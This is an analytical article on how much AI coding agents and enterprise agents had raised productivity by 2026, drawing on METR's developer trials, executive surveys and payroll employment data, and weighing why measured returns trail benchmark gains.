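Developers in the trial took 19% longer with AI, so a job that took 100 minutes without it would have taken 119 minutes with it. They had predicted 76 minutes. After the trial, they still believed AI had saved them time, and their estimate was equivalent to 80 minutes. Economists had predicted 61 minutes, and machine-learning experts 62.

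The developers defined the tasks before random assignment, so AI could not improve the result just by producing more code. Earlier studies that counted lines of code or submitted changes reported gains of 14% to 51%, but both counts can rise without anyone getting more done.

The 19% figure is now mostly out of date. The trial was a hard test for AI because the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, had strict standards, and were already very familiar to the developers. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. The models also came out well before December 2025, when Karpathy thought coding agents began to work. The 39-percentage-point gap between the developers' estimates and the measured effect still matters, because most of the evidence about other work consists of people's own estimates.

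### A trial that people avoided

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

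METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people more selective. Some developers ran several agents at once and did other work while they waited, so they could not say how long a task had taken.

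A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take five hours by hand. AI saves 4% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks to a trial, the measured saving is 4%, but the saving across all ten is about 19%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, tried to adjust for the missing tasks and developers. Its estimates of the speed-up ranged from 5% to 25%, depending on the adjustment, under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour high figures. The first trial may have had the same problem to a lesser degree. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that some important or daunting tasks were left out of that trial because they seemed too risky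 to attempt without AI.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers. The median respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Both answers can be right, because a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of data in a third of the time even if the display adds little to the project.

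METR suspects that even the lower figures are too high. Its own staff, who know how badly the developers in the first trial misjudged their speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR was able to review the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR e-mailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to reply.

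Together, the trials and the survey suggest that by early 2026 agents were saving most programmers some time, though probably much less than they thought.

### How much code agents write

In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Code accounted for about 4% of commits on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. A commit is a saved set of changes, which may be one line or thousands. The figure covers only one agent and dates from the first months when coding agents worked well, so agents' total share is almost certainly higher now.

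Cisco, which makes networking equipment, wants AI to write all the code for 70% of its products by the end of 2027, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. When 32,000 of its employees started working with agents, the company did not know how many tokens they would use, and costs rose with use. Each manager now has a token budget and can switch off an agent that isn't worth its cost.

The share of code that agents write is a poor measure of what a company gains. If an agent writes most of a product's code but programmers spend as long reviewing it as they used to spend writing code themselves, the company saves little. Cisco's budgets come closer to measuring a gain, because each manager has to compare an agent's results with its cost.

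### Was 2025 the year of agents?

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Others in the industry called 2025 the year of agents.

Surveys from 2025 show a lot of interest in agents but little delegation to them. MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy Boston Consulting Group surveyed 2,102 executives in 116 countries for *Agentic AI Blurs Line Between Tool and Teammate* (2025). By November, 35% of companies were "exploring" agents, which may not involve giving them any real work, and another 44% planned to deploy them soon.

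In July 2025, Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders about their trust in AI agents. Only 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run core processes on their own (Lichtenberg, 2025, in *Fortune*). The survey's sponsors, Workato and Amazon Web Services, both sell products for building agents, so they had no obvious reason to want such a low figure.

In August 2025, nearly all the firms surveyed by PYMNTS (2026), a publisher of business news and research, refused to give agents any meaningful authority. But by November, nearly 40% of the product leaders it surveyed would allow agents some autonomous access, including more than half of those at technology companies.

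Altman's forecast was therefore roughly right for programming, although only at the very end of 2025. In most other work, large firms became interested in agents in 2025 and began using them widely in 2026.

### What executives said in 2026

Most large companies now report using agents, but the share that lets them act alone depends heavily on how a survey words the question.

The consultancy Deloitte surveyed 501 senior people at US organisations between April and June 2026. Of their organisations, 42% were testing a few agents or had a few deployments under way, 43% were extending agents to more functions, and 15% had many agents working together at scale. Every organisation in the survey was already at least piloting agents, so the share of all companies using them at scale must be lower than 15%. Deloitte advises companies on such projects and has published a marketing paper with Google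 Cloud, *Turn AI adoption into AI advantage*, on how to scale agents.

Indian IT companies have similar interests. Infosys and the analyst firm HFS Research found that 14% of more than 500 very large companies had deployed agents at scale, close to Deloitte's figure. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS, 2026) surveyed 1,333 leaders in 25 countries, all from organisations with revenues of at least $500 million. Only 10% allowed agents to carry out decisions without human approval across several functions or business areas. A company that let agents act without approval only when settling invoices would not count. TCS had annualised AI revenue of $2.4 billion early in 2026, and its chairman expects the company to have as many agents as employees within three years (Ghosh, 2026).

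In November PYMNTS reported that 89% of large US companies used agents, but 78% would limit them to reading company directories. Another 20% would let agents complete tasks with approval or act independently. The 20% figure combines two very different levels of trust, and what companies would allow may differ from what they do. PYMNTS does research for companies in payments and other industries. Its published summary gives no sample size, and another of its surveys, in July, covered only 60 executives.

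A survey for Avanade, a technology consultancy, seems to contradict all of these. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports that more than half of the 3,600 managers surveyed said AI in their teams could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without approval. But the survey asked about five kinds of AI, including the automation of fixed processes, which many firms used long before they had agents, so a program that files invoices in folders could count. The Tribune's *Indian companies trust AI with greater autonomy* gives a stricter figure from the same survey, with 19% of managers saying that generative AI in their teams finished whole processes without routine approval.

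The last of the large surveys, covering 2,005 executives in 17 industries, is by Genpact, which sells what it calls "agentic operations" and sponsors a Newsweek webinar on the subject. *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment* (Mills, 2026), in Newsweek, reports that 79% had agents in production. StartupCafe's *79% dintre companii folosesc deja agenți AI în activitatea curentă*, a Romanian article on the same survey, adds that only 20% used them widely and consistently across several functions.

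| Survey | What the figure covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PYMNTS | Use agents at all | 89% |
| Genpact | Have agents in production | 79% |
| Avanade | Generative AI acts within rules without routine review, or finishes whole processes alone | 54% |
| PYMNTS | Would let agents complete tasks, with or without approval | 20% |
| Genpact | Use agents widely and consistently across functions | 20% |
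| Avanade | Generative AI finishes whole processes without routine approval | 19% |
| Deloitte | Have many agents working together at scale | 15% |
| Infosys | Have scaled agents | 14% |
| TCS | Let agents decide without approval across several functions | 10% |

The figures for extensive use or wide authority are all between 10% and 20%, even though the surveys used different samples and questions, so it is fairly safe to say that only a minority of large companies have gone that far. But the companies behind the surveys have an interest in results showing that competitors are adopting agents and that doing it well takes expert help.

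Outside programming, companies use agents mostly for repetitive work in which a mistake does limited harm. Deloitte lists customer service and IT, alongside engineering, as areas where companies use agents. Infosys reports the best results in IT operations and customer support. PYMNTS found that 46% of the companies furthest ahead with AI used it to process and reconcile invoices, compared with 26% of those furthest behind.

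### From saved time to money

Executives are much more likely to report faster work than higher revenue. In the TCS survey, 84% ranked productivity as the main source of value from AI, but only 10% had seen revenue rise. In Avanade's survey, 36% reported significant, measurable improvements in efficiency. Among Avanade's Indian respondents, 75% said AI had yet to deliver returns that justified the money and effort, and 74% lacked a formal calculation of those returns that finance teams or senior leaders had reviewed.

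Executives surveyed by Genpact said that, on average, 49% of the AI projects they had funded over the previous two years had delivered the value they expected. Only 15% of the executives had fully connected their AI spending to particular profits or losses, so much of that 49% must rest on impressions. The most common obstacle, named by 46% of the executives, was putting saved time to use. If an agent saves each of a laundry's ten clerks half an hour a day, the laundry gains five hours of work a day. But it makes no more money until the clerks use those hours for something customers will pay for, or until it employs fewer clerks. Few companies seem to have cut staff, since 92% of the respondents who used agents had kept or increased theirs.

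Some companies report good returns. In July, PYMNTS's *AI at Work* found that more than nine in ten large companies with AI built into at least three functions said it was already paying off, compared with a quarter of those that had not built it into any. The survey had only 60 respondents, so each group was small. The companies may also have built AI into the functions where it had already proved profitable. In the November PYMNTS study, 24% of the companies furthest ahead reported revenue growth above 15%, twice the share among those furthest behind. PYMNTS warns that this does not show that AI caused the growth.

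The income of companies that sell AI is easier to verify than their customers' gains, but it measures only what customers are willing to pay. TCS's $2.4 billion also covers all its AI work, and agents are only part of that.

Figures on failed projects are also indirect. The research firm Gartner predicts that more than 40% of agent projects will fail by 2027, an often-quoted figure that is a forecast, not a count of cancelled projects. Deloitte links the predicted failures to old company systems that cannot support the projects.

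### Jobs and productivity

Payroll and national statistics do not depend on what executives believe. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP for 25,000 US firms, which employed 4.6 million workers in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. The lab divides occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how much of their work language models could affect. These are the yearly changes in employment between then and April 2026:

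| Workers | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | +1.1% | +2.0% |
| Aged 22 to 25 | −3.8% | +2.0% |

At these rates, 100 jobs for young people in the most exposed occupations would have fallen to about 88 by April 2026, while 100 in the least exposed would have grown to about 107. The groups that shrank included young software developers and customer service workers, while the number of young home health aides grew. People aged 22 to 25 held only 7.4% of the jobs in the sample, so their losses have little effect on the total.

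The lab also separated occupations in which people mostly delegate whole tasks to AI from those in which they mostly work alongside it. Employment of young workers was weaker where delegation was more common, but had no clear relationship with working alongside AI. This result is the most relevant to agents because they are designed to take on delegated tasks.

Researchers disagree about whether AI caused the fall in junior hiring. The lab cites one study that found sharp falls in junior employment at firms that adopt AI, and little change in senior employment. A Danish study found the same pattern by age, but it was no different at firms that encouraged the use of AI. Another study attributes the fall to remote work, and the Budget Lab at Yale finds little relationship between exposure to AI and total employment. Agents also didn't work well for most of this period, so any effect of AI on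 these jobs must have come largely from chatbots and simpler tools.

If AI did cause the decline, employers may have gained at the expense of young people looking for a first job. Firms that stop hiring juniors save on wages immediately, but they may later have too few experienced people to check agents' work.

The statistics show no clear gain for the economy as a whole. Total factor productivity, the output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain, is rising no faster than in recent years. The lab tracks it as one of 12 indicators of economic transformation, and sets a high bar by defining transformation as explosive growth driven by AI. By May 2026, seven of the 12 showed no evidence of transformation, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of those two is capital's share of income, which was rising long before anyone used agents.

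### Why returns trail test scores

Three things could explain the gap between agents' rapidly improving test scores and these modest returns. Agents may still fall short of what jobs require, firms may not have reorganised their work to take advantage of them, or the gains may be arriving late and going unmeasured.

METR's trials favour the first explanation for programming, that the earlier tools were not good enough. The 16 developers in the first trial took 19% longer with AI. The ten who returned for the second trial were still working on open-source projects but had newer tools, and took 18% less time with them. The size of the change is uncertain because the two groups are not identical, the confidence intervals overlap slightly and the second trial was unreliable, but its direction fits that explanation. Outside programming, Epoch AI found in November 2026 that none of six leading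 models met its standard for an employee. Firms also still keep people closely involved. In Genpact's survey, AI led or fully handled 40% of decision processes, more than twice the share a year earlier, but people still made or checked the decisions in at least 87% of cases. In Deloitte's survey, 70% of respondents said an inability to trust and govern agents was holding them back.

In the PYMNTS study, 51% of executives said internal barriers held AI back more than the technology did. Only 9% of Genpact's respondents said their company had completed a major change in how it operates. Deloitte found that 21% of companies considered their business processes ready for agents, and only 46% of those already using agents at scale did. These results fit the claim in *AI as Normal Technology* that organisations change more slowly than software.

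One of Deloitte's interviewees, who designs AI systems for a healthcare company, said firms add agents to old procedures instead of replacing them because a redesign costs too much and the company has to show a return within three to six months. The gains from these additions may be small. Deloitte's report describes the largest deployments as repeatable uses with quick returns, but its press release, *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), calls many of them "low-ROI" (low return on investment).

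There is plenty of evidence that firms have been slow to reorganise, but it comes mostly from companies that sell reorganisation services. This explanation also overlaps with the first, that agents are unreliable. A laundry that has to check every reply its agent writes has little reason to redesign its accounts department around the agent, so unreliable agents and unchanged departments will often occur together. A better model would then help first by making fewer mistakes and later by making the redesign worth paying for.

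Timing matters too, because Genpact asked about projects from the previous two years, many of which must have begun before agents were dependable even at programming. Companies expect to wait five to six years for payback, according to PYMNTS's *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve* (2026). In Deloitte's survey, 31% of respondents expected to have rebuilt about half of their processes around agents within two years, and 74% within four.

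National statistics could also miss real gains. If programming made up 1% of the economy and agents doubled what programmers produced, total output would rise by only about 1%. Spread over several years, that increase would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in growth.

But poor measurement can hide disappointments as well as gains, as it did for the developers who felt faster while working more slowly. The third explanation is also the easiest to hold without evidence, because it predicts no visible gains yet. It would be much weaker if projects that companies started in 2026, with much better agents, had still not paid off by the early 2030s.
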